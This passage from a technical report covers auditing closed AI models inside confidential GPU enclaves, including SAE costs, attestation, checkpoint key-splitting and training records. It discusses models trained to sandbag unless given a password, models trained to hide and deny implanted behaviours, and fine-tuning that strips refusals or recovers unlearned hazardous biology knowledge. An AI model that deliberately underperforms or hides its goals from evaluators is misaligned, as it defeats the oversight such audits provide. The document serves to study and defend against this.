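Training an SAE on a frontier model would take more of every resource. Providers don't publish the dimensions of their best closed models, so suppose one has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and has a width of 16,384. An SAE with 262,144 latents would have 8.6 billion parameters and 137 gigabytes of training state. If the provider supplies the model's weights at one byte each, the weights and the SAE's training state would take up about 1.14 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of eight B200s but not eight H200s.

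Training this SAE on 8 billion tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or just over a week on eight GPUs. If confidential mode adds a fifth to that time, training would take nearly nine days. That fits within the 20 business days of the European code of practice, but not within the one week that outside evaluators of recent Claude models had. Training on 500 million tokens would take about 13 hours with the same overhead, leaving time to correct a mistake and run it again.

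Very wide SAEs still need too much memory to train on eight B200s. He et al. list an SAE with 34 million latents among those Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet. At the model width assumed here, training an SAE of that size would take about 18 terabytes, twelve times the memory of eight B200s. An auditor would have to work with a coarser SAE than the provider can train for itself.

### Whether SAEs help an audit

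The best evidence in favour comes from auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In the game mentioned earlier, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later gave the same task to an AI agent. They found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to winning. Most outside auditors would not have the search tool.

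A broader test gave weaker results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of a model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained further to deny it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times and offered up to ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat access, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. The most successful tool, which had a second model write varied pieces of text for the target to continue, reached 58.0 percent without using the target's internals.

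SAEs did help with one target, which was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it found the bias in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that needed no access to the target's internals.

This test probably underrates what a careful auditor could do with SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues used SAEs that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B, so they may lack directions that appeared only when the hidden behaviour was added. The agent also kept asking generic coding questions when it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, even though the SAE had shown features about the input and output formats of programming problems. A more capable agent might have followed that clue. However, implanted behaviours may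 be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the scores could overstate how well the agent would find natural ones.

When the auditor already knows what to look for, SAEs offer little advantage over probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Linear probes did better, and in March 2025 the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found SAEs promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results with simpler methods.

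SAEs may also fail to find the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. Real activations may behave differently, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown. An auditor should be very reluctant to conclude that a model lacks a concept just because no latent represents it.

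Researchers are still developing SAEs. Google DeepMind released its largest suite of them nine months after lowering the priority of basic SAE research, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new kind. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAE output is still hard to interpret, and presents a method that translates activations directly into text. Such methods may suit auditors better than SAEs if they prove reliable.

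### Using the provider's SAEs

A provider that already has SAEs for its model could load them into the enclave with the weights. This would save the auditor days of computing, and the SAEs could be wider than any the auditor could train. Releasing an SAE would reveal information about the model, but this problem doesn't arise while the SAE stays inside the enclave.

The auditor would have to trust the provider's work. The provider chose the training text, the layer and the number of latents, and probably wrote the descriptions. It might have left out, perhaps unintentionally, the kind of text that would reveal a problem.

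The auditor can easily check some of this by running the SAE on its own text, measuring the reconstruction error and writing new descriptions from the passages that activate each latent. An SAE made for an unrelated model would fail these checks immediately, but one made for an earlier version of the same model might pass, because SAEs often transfer well between a base model and its chat version.

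Missing latents are much harder to detect. Suppose a hidden behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and the SAE cannot represent those activations. The average unexplained share of the activations would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points. The auditor should therefore measure the error on suspicious prompts separately, since an unusually large error there suggests that the SAE is missing something. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for a shared set of features that auditors could reuse across models, in which whatever those features don't cover is reported as a separate signal.

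The auditor can also continue training the provider's SAE on text it chooses. McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model SAEs this way, starting from the base-model SAEs, and found that it sped up training. The auditor could choose text that focuses on the situations that worry it most. Continued training needs the same code and memory as training from scratch but probably far fewer tokens, so it should fit into a week more easily.

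Given the evidence, an auditor with a specific question should start with probes and varied prompting. SAEs are worth the effort when the question is open-ended and there is time to follow up odd findings. Even then, continuing to train the provider's SAE looks more worthwhile than starting a new one, unless the auditor has reason to suspect the provider is hiding something.

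## Fine-tuning the model under audit

Auditors can use probes and SAEs to study a model without changing it, but fine-tuning creates a second version that behaves differently, which they compare with the original. Changing all the weights takes far more memory than reading them. It can also leave behind a copy of the model with no safeguards, which the provider will want destroyed.

### Why auditors fine-tune

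A model can do badly on a test of a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored it in every sandbagging model. The demonstration had to come from the test the model was failing, and training the model to stop refusing did not work.

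Taylor and colleagues warn that training may recover hidden abilities more easily from a password-locked model than from one that hides them for its own reasons. Some of the honest models also improved after the same training, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do.

Fine-tuning can also show whether a model still has dangerous knowledge that its developers tried to remove through further training, a process called unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. It used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

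The original model answered 70 percent of the questions on a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28 percent, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66 percent. Fine-tuning was especially effective and needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. So few examples are unlikely to teach the subject from scratch, which suggests the knowledge was probably still in the weights. One unlearning method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but the models it produced had trouble writing fluently.

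On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It did so on 60 of the 65 when compared with a private set of prompt attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what prompts that nobody has invented yet might extract, even from a model whose weights stay secret. The main weakness of the evidence is that every version came from the same small model.

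A third purpose is to measure how easily fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, either because the weights are public or because the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Tlaie and Farrell recommend measuring fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning, since even well-meant training can damage them. *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added during safety training largely failed.

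In the most ambitious published example, OpenAI tried to make its own model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing its weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's other abilities. On one biology test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

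SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run four more biology evaluations, on which the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3. But OpenAI did the fine-tuning, and an outsider who tests a model fine-tuned by its provider cannot tell how hard the provider tried. The auditor has to do the training to check that.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning gives the auditor the most freedom, but it requires a gradient and optimizer state for every weight, and the GPUs have to combine all those gradients at every step.

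LoRA's added weights form a small correction to each of the chosen weight matrices:

> W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. The correction has r × (d + k) learned numbers instead of d × k. For an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, that is about 262,000 instead of 67 million.

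A user of the cloud company Verda reports in *Single-B300 Validation of Llama 3.3 70B + Runtime LoRA* that a rank-48 adapter for this model has 621 million parameters. The parameter count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter for the same matrices would have about 207 million, or 0.3 percent of the model's total.

A LoRA adapter saves much more memory than arithmetic. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model forward, two to pass the error back through the layers, and two to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips only the last two. It also reduces communication, mainly because the GPUs exchange 0.4 gigabytes of gradients per step instead of 140. This requires each GPU to hold the whole model, which a B200 can do for a model with 70 billion parameters. If the GPUs split one copy among them, they still have to exchange weights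 or activations.

Both methods usually train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes several replies to each task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. RL suits tasks such as finding flaws in software, because the auditor needs a way to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to achieve it. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried other methods for cybersecurity, including training on examples, and found them minimally effective. Whether RL updates all the weights or only an adapter, the machine has to generate large amounts of text as well as train the model.

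### What fits in memory

Full fine-tuning with Adam typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The table applies this rule to the 70-billion-parameter example, a model the size of GLM-5.1, and Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The figures exclude activations.

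| Job | Memory needed | Eight H100s (0.64 TB) | Eight H200s (1.13 TB) | Eight B200s (1.46 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, all weights | 1.12 TB | Too small | No room for activations | Fits |
| 70B, adapter | 0.14 TB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 744B, all weights | 11.9 TB | Too small | Too small | Needs nine machines |
| 744B, adapter, 8-bit weights | 0.74 TB plus adapter | Too small | Plausible | Plausible |
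| 2.8T, all weights | 44.8 TB | Too small | Too small | Needs 31 machines |
| 2.8T, adapter, 8-bit weights | 2.8 TB plus adapter | Too small | Too small | Needs at least two machines |

Full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model on eight B200s leaves about 340 gigabytes of GPU memory free, or 43 per GPU. Storing every intermediate result could easily fill that. A common solution is to store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest when needed. With one 4,096-token passage per GPU, the stored inputs take about 5.4 gigabytes on each GPU. Recomputing adds roughly a third to the arithmetic.

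The 16-byte rule is a convention, and a job can use less memory. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts model training, lists 8 B200s for Llama 3.3 70B, as the table predicts, but only 64 B200s for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Those 64 GPUs have 11.7 terabytes of usable memory, less than 12 bytes per parameter, so Fireworks AI presumably stores some of the training state more compactly or moves it to CPU memory. At the same ratio, a 744-billion-parameter model would need six machines instead of nine, which is still too many for an enclave because confidential machines exchange data so slowly.

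Adapter training on one machine looks realistic for the 744-billion-parameter model. Even an unusually large adapter, with 1 percent as many parameters as the model, would need only about 120 gigabytes of memory, leaving about 600 gigabytes on eight B200s for activations. Fireworks AI also lists adapter training for Kimi K2.5 on a single machine with eight B300s.

The largest open models are too large for this approach, and some closed ones may be too. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning put extraordinary stress on the team's training, communication and storage systems. The team had to redesign parts of its software to train the model efficiently, and confidential mode would restrict the same systems further.

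RL needs additional memory because the program that generates replies usually needs its own copy of the weights, and many RL methods also keep a copy of the original model to stop the new one from drifting too far. For full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, the two copies take up 280 of the 340 spare gigabytes. One solution is to move the optimizer's data to CPU memory while the model generates replies. Moving the 105 gigabytes per GPU takes about 2 seconds each way normally and 10 to 30 seconds in confidential mode. With an adapter, the optimizer's data is small enough to stay on the GPU, and switching the adapter off restores the original model.

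Some of this work has already run in enclaves. Verma and Drean fully fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and trained an adapter for it, but only in short runs on public weights to measure speed. They also mention measuring the overhead of post-training Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on Hopper GPUs with the company Workshop Labs, but they give no figures and do not say which training method they used. In the GLM-5.1 test that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, Pour Demain ran the model but did not change its weights. No one has published an example of an auditor fine-tuning a provider's secret model in an enclave, or timings for RL in an enclave.

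### How much slower fine-tuning would be

The slowdown from the trusted execution environment would hardly matter for short fine-tuning tests like those of Taylor and Che. At the speed assumed for SAE training, eight GPUs could process 128 examples of 512 tokens each in about 10 seconds, even when training all 70 billion weights. Several passes would take a minute or two. Loading the model and checking the attestation could take longer than the training.

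For longer runs, the published tests suggest that full fine-tuning in bf16 takes 13 to 27 percent longer in confidential mode, and adapter training 42 to 48 percent longer. Verma and Drean explain that an adapter reduces the GPU's work but leaves much of the coordination around each step unchanged. A rough calculation supports this explanation. An adapter step has about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning step, so if confidential mode adds the same number of seconds to both, a 27 percent overhead for full fine-tuning would become 40 percent for an adapter. That is close to the 42 percent measured on B300s. On H200s, the same calculation turns 22 percent into 33, well below the measured 48. The adapter's small matrix multiplications, each launched separately, may account for some of the difference.

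By the same arithmetic, training an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 3.6 hours in confidential mode, still slightly less than the roughly 3.7 hours needed to train all the weights without it. For an adapter on a 744-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, an overhead of 50 percent or more seems possible, because each token uses only some of the weights, which leaves the GPUs less arithmetic to do between launches.

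The slowdown for RL is harder to predict because generating text requires so many launches. If the generating program makes 185 launches per token, as Asad and Grunseid found for vLLM, a batch of 4,000-token replies needs 740,000 launches. Confidential mode adds 12 to 31 microseconds to each launch, or 9 to 23 seconds per batch. Training on the finished replies takes a few thousand launches per batch, adding about a tenth of a second.

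The estimates below assume that generation normally takes 70 percent of an RL run and training takes the rest. The generation figures come from Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200s and Verma and Drean's tests on B300s, and the training figures are the ones given above.

| Generation software | RL on all weights, estimated added time | RL on an adapter, estimated added time |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for confidential mode | 6–12% | 15–18% |
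| Standard vLLM, many requests at once | 37–41% | 46–47% |
| vLLM with CUDA graphs off | 70–74% | 78–80% |

The choice of generation software matters more than whether to train an adapter or all the weights. Longer replies reduce the throughput loss if the software is tuned. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4 percent for 256-token replies to 1.1 percent for 2,048-token replies. Models that reason at length before answering often write more than 2,048 tokens.

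Uneven reply lengths could make the overhead larger than these estimates. Near the end of a batch, most replies have finished and the GPUs are working on a few long ones, so each launch serves fewer tokens. Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model reduces the problem. With a single request, Verma and Drean found that Kimi K2.6 kept 59 percent of its normal speed when split across four GPUs and 46 percent across eight. With 128 requests, the figures were 73 and 68 percent. An auditor whose model fits on four GPUs could therefore run two copies side by side instead of splitting one across eight.

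Speculative decoding, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, may also be counterproductive. It roughly tripled the overhead on one Blackwell GPU, to about 70 percent. The auditor should time a run with and without it.

After each training step, the new weights have to reach the program that generates text. Some RL software passes them through GPU memory shared between two programs, but Protected PCIe mode blocks this sharing on eight-GPU Hopper machines. If the weights go through the CPU instead, each of the eight GPUs receives 17.5 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about 2 to 5 seconds. A rank-16 adapter is only 0.4 gigabytes.

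Available compute limits the audit more than the slowdown does. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU machine for almost five years. Four weeks on that machine provides only about 5,400 GPU-hours. An auditor with one enclave can show that a danger exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

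### Protecting and destroying the weakened copy

After a successful test, the enclave may contain a model that answers requests the original would refuse. Wallace and colleagues did not release theirs. An enclave that protects the original weights also protects the altered ones, but a leak of the altered weights would be worse because whoever obtained them would not have to remove the safeguards.

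The auditor could also misuse the copy without stealing it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a model without refusals for help with a cyberattack. An enclave makes such misuse harder to notice because it hides the auditor's questions from the provider. To prevent this, both parties could approve a program that runs the tests and releases only the scores. Tool use needs particular care. OpenAI let its model browse the web during biology training, but an auditor's enclave would be safer if it gave the weakened model a stored collection of pages instead of a live connection.

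Long runs also have to save checkpoints to disk, outside the enclave's protection. A resumable checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per trained parameter. That is 840 gigabytes when training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 2.5 gigabytes when training only the adapter. Writing the full checkpoint at 1 gigabyte per second takes 14 minutes. If training stopped to do this every hour, the delay would exceed the overhead of confidential mode in some of the full fine-tuning tests.

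The attested software should encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to disk, but it needs a way to recover the key after a crash. The parties can make the release of this key depend on attestation, as with the key to the original weights. NVIDIA does this in its design for confidential containers.

If one party held the whole key, it would have too much power. A provider with the key and a copy of the disk could read the auditor's adapter, which may reveal what the auditor was testing. An auditor with both could read the provider's weights. They can avoid this by splitting the key:

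> K = K_P ⊕ K_A

The provider's key server holds the random number K_P, and the auditor's holds K_A. K = K_P ⊕ K_A, where ⊕ combines the two numbers bit by bit (XOR), so neither number alone reveals anything about K. A sealed checkpoint would then work as follows.

1. The enclave sends its attestation report to both servers.
2. Each server checks the report and sends its half of the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
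3. The enclave combines the halves in protected memory and uses K to encrypt its checkpoints.
4. After a crash, a new enclave repeats the first two steps and resumes from the latest checkpoint.
5. When the audit ends, both servers delete their halves.

If the auditor fixes a bug in the software, its measurement changes, and both servers have to approve the new version before it can open old checkpoints. They should also withdraw approval from versions with known flaws. The servers should record the number and hash of each checkpoint as the enclave saves it, because encryption alone doesn't stop the host from supplying an old checkpoint instead of the latest one.

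The split key also makes deletion easier to trust. Nobody can prove that the host kept no copy of an encrypted file, but the file is useless without K. Nobody can recover the checkpoint as long as one party deletes its half of the key and the approved software never exported K. The copy in memory disappears when the virtual machine stops and the GPUs reset.

However, deletion destroys evidence that could settle a later dispute. Before the keys are deleted, the auditor should save the training data, code version, settings and random seed in its own records. If the provider keeps the original weights, a new enclave can then repeat the run. The result may differ slightly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, but a real finding should still appear.

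### Using the provider's fine-tuning interface

An auditor can avoid most of this work by using the provider's fine-tuning interface. The auditor uploads training data, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the auditor queries the result. The weights never leave those servers.

| | Provider's interface | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's data and questions | Provider can read them | Hidden from the provider |
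| Evidence of what ran | Provider's word | Signed record of the software |
| Training methods | Those the provider offers | Any code both sides approve |
| Internals of the new model | Usually hidden | Open to probes and SAEs |
| Computing power | Provider's cluster | In practice, one machine |
| What the auditor can infer about the model | Little beyond its behaviour | Possibly its size and structure |

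An interface can give its users a lot of control over training. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* offers full fine-tuning of models with up to a trillion parameters and lets customers write their own loss functions and training loops. A provider could build a similar interface for auditors. The interface would have to accept harmful examples, because a filter that rejects them would block the training that the auditor needs.

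The interface is less suitable when the test has to stay secret. Taylor and colleagues' method worked only with a demonstration from the test itself, so the provider would see from the uploaded data what the auditor was about to measure. The auditor also couldn't confirm that the provider trained the right model on all the data.

Fine-tuning in the enclave can reveal the size of the provider's model to the auditor. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. An auditor who writes the training code needs to know the shapes of the matrices, and could also estimate the model's size from memory use and the time per step.

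The provider could instead run its own fine-tuning program inside the enclave. The auditor would send encrypted data, choose from an agreed range of settings, and use attestation to confirm which program is running. The provider's engineers would write the code that handles the model's structure, so the auditor would not need to see that code, though someone the auditor trusts would still have to review it. The auditor could not use custom training methods, but the tests for hidden abilities and unlearned knowledge described here mostly need ordinary fine-tuning. Training an adapter this way on one machine would be a sensible choice for a first audit of this kind.

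## What attestation proves about an audit

An attestation report is evidence that genuine hardware loaded particular software. To trust the result of an audit, both parties also need evidence that the software received the right model and finished the agreed training. The hardware doesn't supply that evidence automatically, but software inside the enclave can add it.

### How the hardware builds a report

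The measurements in a report come from registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When a new component loads, such as the operating system's kernel, the machine combines the component's hash with the register's current value, a process outlined by Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*:

> new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a verifier who knows the expected components can recompute it.

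Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, write the finished report in three parts:

> report = (data, measurements, signature)

The signature covers the other two parts. The software inside the enclave chooses what goes in the data field, which usually includes the verifier's nonce and the enclave's public key, or a hash of them. Without the key, a host could forward a genuine report from one machine while connecting the auditor to another. If the nonce were missing, an attacker who broke into an enclave once could save its report and keys and impersonate it indefinitely. The security firm Trail of Bits found that the nonce was missing in WhatsApp's system for running AI features on private messages, and describes the flaw in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

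The CPU and the GPU produce separate reports. On an Intel machine, a protected program on the host signs the CPU's report, and certificates link that signature to Intel. *EnclaveX* describes the GPU's part:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns its measurements and the nonce, signed with a key that it created at start-up. A permanent identity key in the chip vouches for the signing key.
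3. The verifier checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the GPU's.

A remote auditor also needs evidence that the GPU described in the second report is attached to the machine described in the first report. In Tinfoil's design, according to Gloria Z, a small measured program runs first, checks the GPUs and adds the result to the report that the CPU signs. An auditor who trusts that program can trust its check of the GPUs.

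Attestation takes very little time. *EnclaveX* measured an average of 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU together on a machine with one H200. The test skipped a signature check because the processor was a pre-production model. It also skipped any GPU measurements that the checking software didn't recognise. The test is therefore better evidence of how long attestation takes than of whether the whole chain works on an H200.

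### Four separate claims

An auditor who says "we trained probes on this company's model and found deception" is relying on four claims.

| Claim | What the attestation report contains | What else the parties need |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Signatures that lead back to the chip manufacturers | Up-to-date firmware and uncompromised signing keys |
| The software is known | Hashes of the measured software | Reviewed source code that builds to the same hashes, and control over unmeasured inputs |
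| The weights are the right ones | Nothing by default | A hash of the weights and a link to the model customers use |
| The training ran as agreed | Nothing by default | A signed record linking the inputs and settings to the result |

The report supports the first claim most directly, but even that depends on trusting the manufacturer. Anyone who can certify signing keys for Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could produce a valid report for any software without owning the chip. An attacker who extracts a key from a real chip could also forge reports.

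Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which report to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also makes a leak more likely, because the weights and test data are exposed if any one of the systems fails. A provider worried about theft would probably refuse to run its model on all of them.

### Code and settings outside the measurement

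The measurement has to cover everything that can change what the software does. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded environment variables, which pass settings to a program, after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the variable `LD_PRELOAD` to load extra code, and the attestation report would still have been valid. In another, the host could have described fake hardware devices to the virtual machine and used them to read protected memory. Meta fixed both problems before launch.

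Training software often takes file locations, GPU communication settings and much else from environment variables, so an audit could easily have the first problem. One solution is to include these settings in the attestation. Confidential Space, Google's service for running approved programs in enclaves, does this with a signed token. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the token lists the program's hash, its full command line and any environment variables that the operator changed. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* explains how a data owner can refuse access if the operator changed any of them.

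The data owner still has to write those conditions correctly. In a review of Confidential Space, the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) warned that leaving out one check might let a debugging version of the system reach protected resources.

Training code can also load code after launch that the measurement doesn't cover, such as a package that a script downloads when it starts. The approved software should therefore include every package, and the enclave should have no general internet access. A provider could also hide a program among its model weights, because PyTorch has long saved models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

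Generated code is harder to exclude. PyTorch can compile GPU programs during a run. This is reasonable if the approved software includes the compiler and the run starts with an empty cache. An AI agent that writes its own analysis code is a harder case because neither party can read the code in advance. The approved program can run this code in a sandbox without network access and log a copy of the code. Both parties then depend on the sandbox, so they should review it most carefully.

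### Changes to a running machine

A measurement taken at launch stays the same if someone alters the software afterwards. *EnclaveX* gives an example from Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can use `kubectl exec` to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges and read sensitive data. The hardware still keeps the host out, but the approved software has a feature that lets the administrator in.

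*EnclaveX* prevents some of this by measuring the application separately while the machine runs and giving decryption keys only to that application. It also disables the functions an administrator could use to copy the application's memory. However, it doesn't encrypt that memory separately from the rest of the virtual machine, so the protection depends on having disabled every route to it.

Blocking the administrator altogether seems safer. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM describe a policy inside the enclave that rejects all requests from Kubernetes except the necessary ones. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, includes a hash covering such a policy in the CPU's signed report, so a remote party can check which requests the enclave will accept.

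Kubernetes also complicates attestation because it starts programs on different machines and moves them around, while a hardware report describes only one machine. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), existing systems have not fully solved this. An audit that fits on one machine can avoid these problems by not using Kubernetes.

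Ordinary launch attestation doesn't halt the machine if a model tries to alter its own sandbox or weights. That would require additional software that keeps checking the code and weights during the run. Trask and colleagues suggest that the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the risk more accurately, warning that an administrator with remote login could change the code after the hardware has signed the hash.

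### The right weights

The weights normally enter the enclave after it starts, so the launch measurement is the same whichever model the provider loads. The attested software has to hash the weights itself and put the result in a new report. Schnabl and colleagues do this for the model M, the audit code AC and the audit data AD, and link all three to the result R:

> data = (H(M), H(AC), H(AD), H(R))

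The attestation report is published in a public log. The model's hash doesn't reveal its weights, but the provider cannot later claim that the auditor tested a different file.

The parties have to agree on exactly what to hash. Gloria Z warns that a poor scheme can give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound. This could happen if the scheme leaves out the order of the layers to hide the model's structure. Hashing the weights before the software compresses them is also risky, because compression could change the model. It is safer to hash the weights in the form the GPU will use, together with the name, shape and number format of each matrix. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 70-billion-parameter model takes just over two minutes.

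A correct hash doesn't show that the provider sells the audited model. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. That was possible in the GLM-5.1 test because anyone can download and hash the public weights. A closed model has no public copy to compare, so a provider could load a better-behaved version and still get a valid report. The hash would help expose the swap only if someone, such as a regulator, later inspected the weights that customers use.

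Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from enclaves as well. The serving enclave fetches the audit report from the public log, hashes the model it has received, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. This is the strongest solution, but a demanding one, because the provider would have to run its commercial service in confidential mode.

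Even then, the proof covers only customers who check it. Gloria Z points out that the host could start a second virtual machine with a different model for everyone else. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes this as the difference between proving that something happened and proving that nothing else did. It recommends that auditors return periodically to check that the audited system is still the one in use.

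Providers may also sell a compressed version of the model they submit. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions. The signature proves that the compressed model came from the submitted one, but not that the two behave the same way. In their tests, a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, and the uncompressed model answered 58.9 percent correctly. The two runs also used different context lengths.

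If the provider won't serve its model from enclaves, the auditor can send the same prompts to the enclave and to the public product and compare the answers. The auditor should use prompts that it doesn't mind revealing. Hidden instructions and safety filters in the public product will cause some differences, so this check would probably catch a crude substitution but miss a careful one.

### A record of the training run

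Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) study federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. They note that a training run may differ from what its operator claims because the code has bugs or the operator skipped steps to save money. In an enclave, the operator can't skip steps that the approved code requires. But the code can still have bugs, and the host still decides which encrypted files to deliver and when to shut the machine down.

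The approved program can deal with this by keeping a chained record. It starts by hashing everything that defines the run:

> r₀ = H(H(model) ‖ H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ settings ‖ random seed)

After step t, it adds the hash of the batch and the training loss:

> rₜ = H(rₜ₋₁ ‖ t ‖ H(batch) ‖ lossₜ)

When the program saves a checkpoint, it also adds the file's hash to the record. At the end, the enclave signs the final value together with the hash of the finished probe, SAE or adapter. Changing or removing any entry would change every later value, so anyone who has the entries can check that the record is complete. At 100 bytes per entry, the record of a 100,000-step run would be only 10 megabytes. The individual losses might reveal something about the auditor's data, so the parties may agree to release only the final value.

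*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more demanding method in which the user wraps each training step in software that produces a certificate for an outside verifier. The certificates are so large that the system streams them to the verifier instead of storing them on the training machine. In a confidential audit, the parties would have to check that this stream didn't leak secrets.

Two other designs do not put the GPU in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) fine-tunes the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and saves hashes of its intermediate states, so that a CPU enclave can later repeat parts of the work and compare the results. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a CPU enclave holds the model and the optimizer state, sends the gradient calculations to an outside GPU, and repeats a random sample of them.

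Random checks are much better at catching frequent errors than rare ones. If a fraction f of the steps are wrong, n independent checks find at least one wrong step with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 100 checks, the probability is about 63 percent if one step in 100 is wrong, but only about 1 percent if one step in 10,000 is wrong. The outside GPU also exposes the data and weights to its operator. These methods could suit a provider-hosted audit if the auditor has no secrets to protect, but they can't replace a GPU enclave when both sides have secrets.

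Repeating a run is an inexact check because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add gradients in a different order each time, and training can amplify the small differences. Two correctly executed runs can therefore produce adapters that behave almost identically but have completely different hashes.

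The hash of an adapter can identify the file that a particular run produced, but a second run may not produce an identical file, so the parties should agree beforehand how close the two runs' scores must be. They can also repeat a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint, where differences have less time to grow. PyTorch has settings that make many operations repeatable, though they can slow training and don't guarantee the same result on different hardware.

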